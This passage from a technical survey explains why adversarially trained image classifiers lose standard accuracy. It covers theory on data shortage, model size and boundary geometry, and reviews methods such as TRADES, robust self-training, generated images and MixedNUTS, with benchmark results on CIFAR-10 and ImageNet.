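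Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed tasks with a far larger gap. Each example has many strong features, which are +1 or −1 at random, and one weak feature with a tiny magnitude. A fixed table assigns a label to every combination of strong features, and the sign of the weak feature always matches that label. A classifier that uses the weak feature is always right. But an adversary can set that feature to zero, so a robust classifier has to reproduce the table, which has no pattern to learn.

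With 50,000 training examples, their construction uses 22 strong features, which have about 4.2 million combinations. The examples cover at most 1.2% of these, so on average no learner can exceed 50.6% robust accuracy. A classifier that ignored the weak feature would have about the same standard accuracy, even though someone who knew the table could classify every example correctly, with or without the adversary. This loss is nearly the largest possible in a two-class task, and none of it comes from an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness. It is a worst case, since photographs surely have more regular patterns than a random table.

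Prach and Lampert trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 to see how much data matters for real images. They used 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can change by no more than the input does. This property guarantees a minimum robust accuracy. With perturbations limited to an ℓ2 norm of 36/255, each doubling of the training set raised the guaranteed accuracy by about five points. They trained longer on the smaller subsets to keep computation constant. Increasing computation alone helped much less.

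They also found that CIFAR-10 resembles their artificial tasks in one respect. They split its images into 3,072 principal components and trained ordinary networks on some of them. These components are directions in pixel space, ordered by how much the images vary along them.

| Components kept | Share of the variation | Standard accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 72% | 43% |
| 513 to 3,072 | 2% | 85% |
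| 2,049 to 3,072 | 0.02% | 39% |

The components with little variation are very informative, but small perturbations can overwhelm them. The first 16 components are large enough to withstand perturbations, yet networks that fit them on the training images classify new images poorly. When Prach and Lampert combined components 1 to 16 with components 513 to 3,072, an ordinary network reached 86% standard accuracy, while a robust network reached only 35% robust accuracy.

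### How correct extra data can mislead a learner

A shortage of data can also lower standard accuracy directly. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* with a regression task in which the learner estimates the three coefficients of y = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃ from noiseless data. Many sets of coefficients fit a small training set exactly, and the learner picks the set whose squares have the smallest sum. This preference stands in for the tendency of large networks to find simple solutions.

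Suppose the true coefficients are 5, 1 and 4, and the only training point is [0, 0, 1], with value 4. This point determines the third coefficient but gives no information about the other two, so the learner estimates 0, 0 and 4.

Adding the point [1, 1, 0] with its correct value, 6, forces the first two coefficients to add up to 6. The smallest solution splits this total equally, so the three coefficients become 3, 3 and 4. The error in the first coefficient falls from 5 to 2, but the error in the second rises from 1 to 2.

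Whether this helps depends on how much each input varies on new examples. With λ₁ and λ₂ for the average squares of x₁ and x₂, and assuming that the inputs are uncorrelated, the standard risk is

before: λ₁θ₁² + λ₂θ₂²

after: (λ₁ + λ₂)(θ₁ − θ₂)² / 4

If θ₁ + θ₂ is positive, the extra point raises the risk exactly when

λ₂(θ₁ − 3θ₂) > λ₁(3θ₁ − θ₂)

With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 10, the left side is 20 and the right side is 14, and the risk rises from 35 to 44. With λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, the left side is 2 and the right side is still 14, and the risk falls from 26 to 8. The extra point is correct in both cases, but it raises the risk when the learner's bias toward small coefficients moves the error into an input that varies a lot.

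Theorem 1 in the same paper extends this to any number of inputs and extra points. Let Σ be the matrix of average products of the inputs, which here has λ₁ and λ₂ on its diagonal. Let v be the part of the true coefficients that the learner discovers from the extra data, and w the part that remains unknown. Then

risk before − risk after = vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv

The first term, the benefit of learning v, is never negative, but the second can be, because learning v may worsen the errors that remain. In the example, v = (3, 3, 0) and w = (2, −2, 0). The first term is 99 and the second is −108, so they sum to −9, which accounts for the increase of 9.

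Raghunathan and colleagues derive three conditions under which extra data cannot raise the risk:

- Σ is the identity matrix, so an error in any coefficient costs the same.
- The training and extra points together determine every coefficient.
- There is one extra point, and it lies along an eigenvector of Σ. In the example, [1, 0, 0] would be safe, and would lower the risk from 35 to 10.

The second condition shows why enough data removes the problem.

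The point [1, 1, 0] is not a small perturbation of [0, 0, 1], and the two points have different values. A second example is closer to adversarial training. The true function is a staircase, and the learner fits a cubic spline, a smooth curve that bends as little as possible. Given a few points on different steps, the spline is nearly a straight line that follows the staircase from bottom to top. Adversarial training adds slightly shifted copies of each point with the same value, since moving slightly along a step does not change its height. These copies force the curve to be flat around each training point. Where training points are rare, the curve can then move away from the staircase.

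The staircase is a perfect predictor, with no error on shifted or unshifted points. The learner fails because it has learned the shape of a few steps at the expense of the overall slope. Training points on every step would correct this. For the accuracy loss to be large, the true function must also be more complex than the one ordinary training finds, as a staircase is more complex than a line.

### Does the loss grow or shrink with more data?

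If limited data causes the loss, more data should reduce it. Experiments appear to disagree on whether it does. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on increasing numbers of images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. With few images, adversarial training sometimes improved standard accuracy, mainly on MNIST. The benefit faded as they added images, and the robust networks eventually had lower standard accuracy than the ordinary ones.

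Raghunathan and colleagues found the opposite trend on CIFAR-10. They trained a Wide ResNet on all 50,000 training images and on random subsets as small as 1,250 images. Adversarial training lowered standard accuracy, but the drop shrank as the number of images grew. They suggest that it might vanish with infinite data.

The two studies' results are similar where they can be compared directly. On all of CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255 and an equal mix of unaltered and adversarial images, Tsipras and colleagues' network lost 2.1 points of standard accuracy and Raghunathan and colleagues' lost 1.9. At 1/255, Raghunathan and colleagues' network lost 0.5 points. Tsipras and colleagues mostly used larger limits, 4/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST. Raghunathan and colleagues did not test limits above 2/255 in this experiment because their network was too small to fit the perturbed images.

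Two theoretical papers by overlapping teams suggest that the difference in limits may matter. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained linear classifiers on normally distributed features. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, examined only the adversarially trained classifier. Both papers cap the size of each weight and measure performance by the average score in favor of the correct class rather than the share of correct answers.

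In this setting, adversarial training should give a feature its full weight if its average signal in the training data exceeds ε, and no weight otherwise. This is how the loss develops for a single feature whose true signal is 1 and whose noise has a standard deviation of 2, as a percentage of the best possible score:

| Training examples | Loss at ε = 0.5 | Loss at ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9% |
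| 16 | 11% | 80% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 99% |

At ε = 0.5 the adversary is weak, meaning that ε is below the true signal. With few examples, the ordinary and robust classifiers differ little because neither has learned much. With more, the ordinary classifier learns the signal first, and the robust one catches up once there are enough examples to make clear that the signal is above ε. At ε = 1.5 the adversary is strong, and more data only makes adversarial training more certain to discard the feature.

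The table uses a corrected version of a formula printed in both papers. The printed formula reverses the weight of a feature whose average signal is below ε, although a weight of zero gives a lower adversarial loss. This mistake doubles the loss in Chen and colleagues' theorem but does not change when the loss rises or falls. It has a larger effect on Min and colleagues' theorem. They describe a medium regime, where ε is just below the signal strength and the robust classifier's own error falls, rises and falls again as data grow. With the correct weights, this regime disappears and the error falls steadily for any ε below the signal strength. In their strong regime, where ε is above the signal strength, more data still eventually makes the robust classifier worse.

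Simulations that count wrong answers do not depend on the formula, and they do show an intermediate regime. With a signal of 1, Min and colleagues found that more data reduced the error at limits up to 0.5 and increased it at limits above 1. At limits between 0.7 and 1, the error rose and then fell as data was added.

These regimes partly reconcile the results. The shrinking accuracy loss at 1/255 and 2/255 fits the late stage of the weak regime. The growing loss in Tsipras and colleagues' experiments fits either the strong regime or the early stage of the weak one. These are hard to tell apart because the early stage becomes arbitrarily long as ε approaches the signal strength. A loss that is still growing at 50,000 images therefore might not persist with infinite data, and a shrinking loss at 2/255 does not show that the loss would vanish at 8/255.

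The theory does not explain why adversarial training sometimes helped when there were few training images, because the robust classifier in Chen and colleagues' model never scores higher than the ordinary one. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that the perturbed images act as extra training data. On MNIST, a good classifier should ignore small changes anyway, and a network with few examples benefits from being taught to ignore them. The effect was weaker on the photographs, which may be why it did not appear in Raghunathan and colleagues' experiment.

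### Are the networks too small?

Even with unlimited data, training can only find classifiers that the network can represent. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that a trade-off can arise among simple classifiers even when a more complex one avoids it.

In Nakkiran's first example, each feature equals the label, +1 or −1, with probability 0.51 and its opposite otherwise. The adversary may change each feature by up to 0.5. With 40,000 features, a linear classifier that adds them up is right more than 99.9% of the time without an attack. The sum typically favors the correct label by about 800, but the adversary can shift it by 20,000. Using fewer features does not make the linear classifier both accurate and robust. With three features, its standard accuracy is 51.5% and its robust accuracy is 13%, and with one, both are 51%. Rounding every feature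 to +1 or −1 before adding them up would completely undo the attack, but a linear classifier cannot perform that step.

The second example, from Nakkiran, needs far more than rounding. As in Prach and Lampert's tasks, a fragile feature reveals the label, and a robust classifier has to work it out from the other features. The obstacle in their tasks is data. Here it is computation, because the rule is fixed and could be known in advance, but computing it takes time that grows exponentially with the number of features.

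Later theoretical work links robustness to network size. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) describe a result that a network needs more parameters to make its output less sensitive to changes in its input. The experimental evidence is mixed. Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks were more robust, up to a point, and in the matched ImageNet comparison deeper ResNets lost less standard accuracy. But extra depth may help for reasons other than enabling the network to represent a robust classifier.

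Raghunathan and colleagues object that deep networks can fit even randomly labelled images, so they can hardly be too simple. In a more direct test, Prach and Lampert trained robust networks that fitted the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly, with guarantees even against ℓ2 perturbations of length 1, but did much worse on test images. A single architecture also reached 93.2% standard accuracy with one training loss and 61.7% guaranteed robust accuracy with another. They conclude that network size is not currently the limiting factor. However, fitting 50,000 images is easier than fitting every possible photograph, and they expect larger networks to help once training sets are much larger.

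### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy too

Adversarial training usually lowers standard accuracy somewhat and raises robust accuracy a lot. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, found conditions under which it lowers both. They studied "directed" attacks, which use their whole budget to weaken the information that identifies the class, such as a patch that covers part of an object.

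Their theoretical model has one informative feature and many that are pure noise. For example, the informative feature could be 6 for one class and −6 for the other, with 999 noise features that each have a standard deviation of 1. The adversary can change only the informative feature, by up to 4, so a classifier that uses only that feature is always right, with or without the attack.

With only 50 training examples, some combination of the noise features will also separate the two classes by accident. Training selects the linear classifier that keeps the examples as far as possible from its decision boundary. This classifier weights the informative feature and the accidental combination in proportion to how well each separates the training examples, about 6 to 4.4. Under attack, it is wrong about 0.3% of the time.

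Adversarial training moves every training example 4 units towards the boundary, as if the informative feature were only 2. The weights on the informative feature and the noise are then in the ratio 2 to 4.4, so the classifier relies mostly on noise. Its error under attack is about 18%. Clarysse and colleagues proved that in this model, the error under attack rises steadily with the perturbation limit used in training whenever there are fewer examples than noise features.

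The same happened with images. Adversarial training against 2-by-2-pixel black squares gave a higher robust error than ordinary training on small subsets of CIFAR-10, but a lower one on large subsets. In another test, networks had to tell water birds from land birds while an adversary changed the lighting on the bird. Adversarial training raised the robust error with fewer than about 200 training images and lowered it with more. Stopping training early did not remove the effect. A more thorough search for the worst square during training made the result worse, because the squares then covered more of the useful information.

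The finding does not carry over to the usual ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks on full-size training sets, where adversarial training greatly improves robust accuracy. Most of the perturbation in these attacks may go to features that have little to do with the object. But the mechanism is also relevant to standard accuracy, because weakening the true signal during training makes the classifier rely more on accidental patterns when there are few examples.

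### How far does the best boundary move?

Even without limits on data or networks, the adversarial objective itself may favour a less accurate classifier. In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) bound this effect for two-class tasks. They assume unlimited data and an unrestricted classifier, and compare the region that the Bayes-optimal classifier assigns to a class with the region that minimises the adversarial risk.

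Within any bounded part of the input space, the distance between the two regions is at most

- a constant times √ε, if the Bayes-optimal boundary may have corners
- a constant times ε, if the boundary is smooth

The proof requires that the probabilities of the two classes change gradually near the boundary, and that one class becomes clearly more likely as soon as an input moves away from it. An earlier bound by two of the same researchers was proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of values in the input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so this bound hardly shrinks as ε falls.

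The boundary moves because an adversary can change the classifier's answer for every example within ε of it, so a longer boundary leaves more examples exposed. In two dimensions, cutting off a corner at a distance h from its tip shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to h, which reduces the adversarial risk by about εh. The piece cut off has an area of about h², and the two classes are almost equally likely there, so the cut adds only about h³ in errors. This is smaller than the reduction as long as h is below roughly √ε. On a smooth curve there is less length to save, and the best shift is roughly proportional to ε.

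For small limits, the loss of standard accuracy is even smaller. The two classes are almost equally likely near the boundary, so misplacing it by a distance h adds errors in proportion to h². If the boundary is smooth, the loss of standard accuracy is therefore at most proportional to ε², and halving the limit ε would cut this bound to a quarter. In Tsipras and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, however, each halving of the limit reduced the loss by only slightly more than half. This suggests that something other than a slight shift of a smooth boundary caused much of the loss, although the bound may not apply at limits this large.

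Theorem 2.1 of Tsipras and colleagues covers all classifiers, although Morris and colleagues describe it as a theorem about linear classifiers when they contrast their own result with it. The two results are compatible because Tsipras and colleagues assume ε is at least 2η, while Morris and colleagues bound what happens as ε shrinks for a fixed distribution.

Whether 8/255 is small enough depends on the constants in the bound. For smooth boundaries, the constant grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. If the remaining factor were 1, the bound for a CIFAR-10 picture would be 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96, which is useless when pixel values run from 0 to 1. The result therefore guarantees that the trade-off fades at sufficiently small limits, but it does not show that the usual limits are small enough. Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite training sets, in which the required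 number of examples grows at least as fast as ε^(−1.5d). For CIFAR-10 pictures at 8/255, that number has more than 6,000 digits.

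## How much of the loss can better training recover?

Better training has recovered part of the standard accuracy that adversarial training loses, mostly by giving networks more images to learn from. When ordinary and robust CIFAR-10 networks both learned from 500,000 extra images, the loss in standard accuracy fell from 7.9 to 4.6 percentage points. Many other methods gain less than a point, or raise either standard or robust accuracy while lowering the other.

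A method reduces the trade-off only if it raises standard accuracy without lowering robust accuracy, or loses less of one for the same gain in the other than earlier methods did. If the method uses extra images, the fair baseline is an ordinary network trained on the same images, since they may help that network too.

### TRADES

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error, which is one minus robust accuracy, into two parts:

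robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is their name for standard error. Boundary error is the share of examples that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, so a permitted perturbation can change the answer. One of their CIFAR-10 networks has 84.92% standard accuracy and 56.61% robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. Its robust error is therefore 43.39%, made up of 15.08% natural error and 28.31% boundary error. The network of Mądry and colleagues has less natural error (12.70%) but more boundary error (40.26%).

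The equation holds for every classifier, so it does not imply a trade-off. To show that the two errors can conflict, Zhang and colleagues built a task in which the input is a single number, spread evenly between 0 and 1. They divide this range into strips of width ε, whose labels alternate between −1 and +1. The Bayes-optimal classifier labels every unaltered input correctly. But every input is within ε of a neighbouring strip, so this classifier's robust error is 100%. A classifier that always outputs +1 is wrong half the time with or without an adversary, and its robust error of 50% is the lowest possible.

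This conflict depends on perturbations that change the true label, as in Tramèr and colleagues' digit experiments. If the adversary could move an input by only a tenth of a strip's width, the Bayes-optimal classifier would have a robust error of about 20%, and no other classifier would do better. The example therefore supports a trade-off in principle only for tasks where the perturbation limit is large compared with the distance between classes.

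Zhang and colleagues used the split to design a training method called TRADES, which minimises

E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max L(f(x), f(x + δ)) ], where the maximum runs over every permitted δ

The loss L(f(x), y) rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The rest of the formula penalises any difference between the network's outputs for an unaltered image and its perturbed version, whether or not those outputs are correct. This pushes the decision boundary away from the training images. Adversarial training instead compares the output for the perturbed image with the true label, so it has no separate setting for how much weight to give robustness.

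The penalty and its gradient are both zero at the unaltered image, so the attack used in training starts from a tiny random change and then follows the gradient as PGD does. For two-class tasks, Zhang and colleagues proved that an objective of this form gives an upper bound on the robust error, and that no tighter bound holds for all distributions and classifiers.

The weight 1/λ moves a network along the trade-off. These are their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031, or about 8/255:

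| Weight 1/λ | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 gained 6.4 points of robust accuracy for each point of standard accuracy lost. Raising it from 4 to 5 gained only a third of a point for each point lost. On MNIST, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, standard accuracy fell only from 99.41% to 99.16% over the whole range of weights.

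Changing the weight in TRADES only chooses another point on the trade-off, but the method itself also improves slightly on ordinary adversarial training. With a weight of 1, a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, had 88.64% standard and 49.14% robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' network, with the same architecture and training images, had 87.30% and 47.04%. With standard training, a WideResNet-34-10 reached 95.29% standard accuracy, so TRADES still lost 6.7 points at a weight of 1 and 10.4 points at a weight of 6.

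### Robust self-training

If a shortage of data causes part of the loss, extra images should help even without labels. Robust self-training uses them as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled images.
2. Use this network to label the extra images.
3. Train a new network on all the images, with one loss for unaltered images and another for perturbed ones.

Raghunathan and colleagues showed that correct extra data can raise the standard risk when a learner has too few examples. They prove in Theorem 2 that robust self-training avoids this in linear regression. They assume that the true value is a noiseless weighted sum of the inputs, that permitted perturbations never change this value, and that unlabelled inputs are unlimited.

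Under these assumptions, robust self-training is limited to models that fit every labelled example exactly and whose predictions do not change under any permitted perturbation. Among these, it selects the model whose predictions have the smallest average squared difference from the ordinary model's over the unlabelled inputs. By the theorem, this model's standard risk is no higher than the ordinary model's, and its adversarial risk equals its standard risk.

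The proof is geometric. The average squared difference between two models' predictions acts as a squared distance, and a model's standard risk is its squared distance from the true model. Because the true model satisfies all the constraints, moving from the ordinary model to the nearest one that satisfies them cannot increase the distance to the true model. Similarly, moving from a point to the nearest point on a line cannot take it further from any other point on the line.

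The same rule prevents the rise in risk in Raghunathan and colleagues' example with true coefficients of 5, 1 and 4, where adding a correct point raised the risk from 35 to 44. Choosing the nearest model by the distance above gives about 5.45 and 0.55 for the first two coefficients, and the risk falls to 2.3. This is possible because the unlabelled inputs show which coefficients affect predictions most.

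Raghunathan and colleagues then tested robust self-training on CIFAR-10, using the WideResNet-28-10 architecture and an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The 500,000 extra images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web.

| Training | Extra images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
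| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with robust self-training | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES, with robust self-training | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The attack was a gradient attack with 20 steps, which is weaker than AutoAttack, so the true robust accuracies are probably lower.

Without extra images, adversarial training lost 7.9 points of standard accuracy. With robust self-training, which used extra images, the loss was 4.6 points relative to ordinary self-training, which used the same images and reached 96.4%. Comparing it with a network trained without those images gives a loss of only 3.4 points, which understates the trade-off. For TRADES, the matched loss fell from 11.2 to 6.7 points. Robust self-training therefore removed about 40% of the loss in standard accuracy, and it also raised robust accuracy by 12.7 points for adversarial training and 7.7 points for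 TRADES.

The training loss on unaltered extra images is essential to this result. A related method that trained the model only to give consistent answers on perturbed versions of these images reached 56.5% robust accuracy but only 83.2% standard accuracy.

With smaller perturbation limits, robust self-training gave higher standard accuracy than ordinary training at every labelled-set size that Raghunathan and colleagues tried. The gain was about three times as large with few labelled images as with many. Robust self-training also used unlabelled images that the ordinary networks did not have, so part of the gain may come from the images themselves.

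### Rotations and translations

Robust training does not lower standard accuracy for every kind of perturbation. Raghunathan and colleagues also considered an adversary that can rotate a CIFAR-10 image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about 10% of its size. They trained a smaller network, WideResNet-40-2, either on random transformations of each image or on the worst of ten.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
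|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6% | 0.2% |
| Random transformations | 95.1% | 67.7% |
| Worst of ten | 95.0% | 73.9% |
| Random, with robust self-training | 95.8% | 70.9% |
| Worst of ten, with robust self-training | 95.8% | 75.1% |

Training on the worst of ten transformations raised robust accuracy by 73.7 points and standard accuracy by 0.4 points. Standard accuracy probably rose because objects in ordinary photographs already vary in angle and position, so learning to ignore these changes also helps on new images. Robust self-training added 0.7 to 0.8 points of standard accuracy, but this experiment included no ordinary network trained on the same extra images. In the ℓ∞ experiment, those images raised an ordinary network's standard accuracy by 1.2 points, so they could explain the whole gain here.

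### Generated training images

Extra photographs are not always available, so researchers also train on pictures from diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used a diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. They trained WideResNet-28-10 networks with TRADES for the same number of steps, varying only the number of generated images. The table shows the best results during training at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack.

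| Generated images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.55% | 54.37% |
| 100,000 | 88.20% | 58.85% |
| 500,000 | 90.76% | 62.76% |
| 1 million | 91.13% | 63.35% |
| 50 million | 91.24% | 64.53% |

A million generated images raised standard accuracy by 6.6 points and robust accuracy by 9.0. They also stopped a form of overfitting in which robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on test images. Without the generated images, robust accuracy on test images fell from 54.37% to 45.29% by the end of training.

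The quality of the generated images mattered as well as the quantity. When the diffusion model took only five steps to make each image, the images were much less realistic, and the network trained with them had 88.92% standard accuracy and 57.78% robust accuracy. With 20 steps, standard accuracy rose to 91.12% and robust accuracy to 63.35%.

The gain can also depend on how many real images the generator was trained on. On Tiny ImageNet, a generator trained on that dataset alone raised standard accuracy from 51.56% to 53.62% and robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40%. A generator trained on the full ImageNet dataset raised them to 65.19% and 31.30%. Much of the larger gain probably comes from information in the additional real images.

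The CIFAR-10 network improved little beyond 500,000 images, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to its limited size. A larger network, WideResNet-70-16, reached 93.25% standard and 70.69% robust accuracy with 50 million images and longer training. Longer training also improved the WideResNet-28-10 and produced the version on RobustBench, whose standard accuracy is 2.3 points lower than the ordinary network's.

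The trade-off is smaller in these results than in earlier robust networks, but the size of the remaining loss is uncertain. The 2.3-point gap is between a robust network trained with generated images and an ordinary network trained without them. If the images would also make the ordinary network more accurate, the loss between networks trained on the same data is larger than 2.3 points.

Extra data also changes the effect of the TRADES weight. With a million generated images, lowering the weight from 5 to 2 raised standard accuracy by 1.3 points and lowered robust accuracy by 1.0. Raising it from 5 to 8 lowered standard accuracy by 0.9 points without improving robust accuracy, so some robust networks lose standard accuracy unnecessarily.

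Diffusion models can also help if a classifier is trained to make its internal features resemble theirs. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) found that this consistently improved adversarial training across the datasets and settings tested.

### How far can scale go?

Bartoldson and colleagues studied how much further larger networks and more generated images could take this approach. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million images, then fitted formulas for the loss on test images. In the simplest case, where the generated images are as good as real ones, one formula is

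loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants estimated from the training runs. Larger networks and datasets reduce the parts of the loss that depend on N and D, but E stays the same.

The formulas suggested that earlier researchers had used networks too large for the amount of computation they used in training. With the same amount of computation as Wang and colleagues' best network, a network less than a third the size reached 71.59% robust accuracy, which is 0.9 points higher, and 93.11% standard accuracy, which is 0.1 points lower. The largest training run in the same study produced the top network on RobustBench. Compared with Wang and colleagues' best, it gained 3.0 points of robust accuracy but only 0.4 points of standard accuracy.

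The formulas predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, close to the researchers' estimate for people, even with unlimited computation and perfect generated images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 modern chips. The largest training run used a little over 10²¹, so the prediction extends the formulas to about a billion times more computation than anyone had tested.

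The formulas do not predict how far robust networks would still trail ordinary ones in standard accuracy. They describe a loss that combines errors on unaltered and perturbed images, and Bartoldson and colleagues did not fit matching formulas for ordinary networks.

### Changing the definition of robust error

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) argues that part of the trade-off comes from the robust loss itself. Adversarial training trains a model to give the same output throughout the region around an image. If the true label probabilities change within that region, even a classifier that outputs them exactly has a positive loss.

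Their alternative, SCORE (self-consistent robust error), compares the network's output for a perturbed image with the true label probabilities for that same perturbed image. Suppose 70% of the pictures that look like a certain thumbnail show a cat, but only 60% of those that look like a slightly altered version do. Adversarial training pushes the network's output for the altered version towards 70%, while SCORE pushes it towards 60%. A classifier that outputs the true probabilities has no error under SCORE, with or without perturbations. In the task with alternating strips, SCORE would not penalise the Bayes-optimal classifier for changing its answer where the true label changes.

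This removes the conflict by changing what counts as an error, but it does not raise a network's accuracy under the usual definition. Nobody knows the true probabilities for a perturbed photograph, so in practice Pang and colleagues use bounds on SCORE, which lead them to train with a squared-error loss instead of the usual cross-entropy.

The practical gain from SCORE, Pang and colleagues' method, is small. Wang and colleagues list results for networks trained with a million images from an older diffusion model. With WideResNet-28-10, SCORE reached 88.10% standard and 61.51% robust accuracy, compared with 87.33% and 60.73% for a method without it. With WideResNet-70-16, SCORE's standard accuracy was almost the same as the other method's, and its robust accuracy was 0.5 points lower. The SCORE networks trained for half as many epochs, or passes through the data, which may have lowered their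 accuracy.

### Using adversarial images to improve ordinary accuracy

*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) introduced AdvProp, which, unlike the other methods here, is meant to raise standard accuracy rather than make a classifier withstand attacks. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale values using their average and spread. These statistics differ between unaltered and adversarial images, so AdvProp uses separate normalisation layers for each kind and shares the other weights. After training, it discards the normalisation layers for adversarial images.

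Compared with ordinary training on the same ImageNet photographs, AdvProp raised the standard accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large network, by 0.7 points and its accuracy on images with common corruptions by 6.5 points. A network can therefore learn features from adversarial images that help on unaltered ones. But AdvProp does not resolve the trade-off, because it processes unaltered images with some layers that were never trained on adversarial ones.

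### Combining and modifying trained networks

Another approach combines a robust network with an ordinary one. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, average the probabilities that the two networks give to each class:

mixed probability = (1 − α) · ordinary probability + α · robust probability

The robust network's weight α must be at least one half, because otherwise a fooled ordinary network could override even a fully confident robust one. With α = 2/3, the ordinary network can add at most 1/3 to the probability of a wrong class, so the mixture stays correct if the robust network's probability for the right class is more than 0.5 higher than for any other.

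This works because robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. On unaltered images, the ordinary network can correct the robust network's uncertain mistakes. Under attack, the robust network is often confident enough to outweigh the ordinary one. MixedNUTS strengthens this effect by applying a formula with three adjustable constants to the robust network's scores, so that high confidence increases and low confidence decreases. Neither network needs further training, and choosing the constants takes seconds once the robust network has been attacked on a small set of images.

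MixedNUTS is the leaderboard combination that gained nearly eight points of standard accuracy on CIFAR-100 and lost less than one point of robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it reached 95.19% standard accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy, a gain of 1.9 points and a loss of 1.0 compared with Wang and colleagues' best network. Lowering the TRADES weight gained only 1.3 points for about the same loss, so the mixture improves the trade-off slightly on CIFAR-10 and a great deal on CIFAR-100. Bai and colleagues tested the mixture with AutoAttack and stronger attacks adapted to it, so gradient masking is less likely to explain the results.

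The main drawback is having to run two networks on every image, which in the CIFAR-10 version have about 500 million weights in total. The ordinary network may also have been trained on more data. On ImageNet, for example, MixedNUTS can use one trained on the much larger ImageNet-21k collection. Bai and colleagues assume in their analysis that the ordinary network is right whenever the robust network is. Under that assumption, the mixture can't have higher standard accuracy than the ordinary network.

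Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, modify a single robust network after training. They compute the average and standard deviation of each channel, a group of related values inside the network. When the modified network classifies an image, it replaces any value close to its channel's average with that average and leaves other values unchanged. They reason that small deviations carry little useful information but give an adversary something to exploit. The method requires one pass through the training images and a search for the best cut-off.

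Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse raised the robust accuracy of the top CIFAR-10 network by 1.6 points, while standard accuracy hardly changed. On ImageNet, it raised the best robust accuracy by 2.6 points. However, MeanSparse replaces values within a range with a constant, which makes the gradient zero in that range and can cause gradient masking. The adapted attack on RobustBench removed the CIFAR-10 gain, so that gain may come from a weakness in the AutoAttack test. The ImageNet result needs a similar check.

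### Methods from 2026

Recent changes to adversarial training have produced smaller gains than extra data did. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, studied training images that a network classifies correctly but that a perturbation of only a tenth of the usual limit can make it misclassify. Reducing the perturbations for these images during training hardly changed robust accuracy, and a suitable reduction raised standard accuracy. Reducing the perturbations for the other images made the network much less robust.

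Their method, RAAT, therefore uses weaker perturbations for images near the boundary. It also makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping or flipping it, and attacks both. It trains the network to match its output for a blend of the attacked copies to the same blend of its outputs for the unattacked ones. This encourages the output to change gradually as the image changes.

With ordinary adversarial training, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reached 82.92% standard accuracy and 46.74% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. RAAT raised these to 83.69% and 47.94%. Adding RAAT to ReBAT, a stronger method, produced gains of 0.7 and 0.9 points. RAAT improved both measures without extra images, so it reduces the trade-off, but only slightly. The main comparisons don't include a network trained without adversarial examples. Measured against the 93.02% that Bunzel uses for such a ResNet-18,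 RAAT reduces the loss in standard accuracy from 10.1 to 9.3 points.

Sparse fine-tuning starts from an ordinary network and changes only a small part of it. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) found that 5% of the weights in the vision transformer ViT-B received 68% of the total gradient during adversarial training. Setting these weights to zero in a robust network lowered its accuracy under PGD attacks from 43.60% to 3.70%, while zeroing a random 5% lowered it only to 39.48%. The paper's method, SAFT, finds the most important weights in one pass through the training set and then trains only those.

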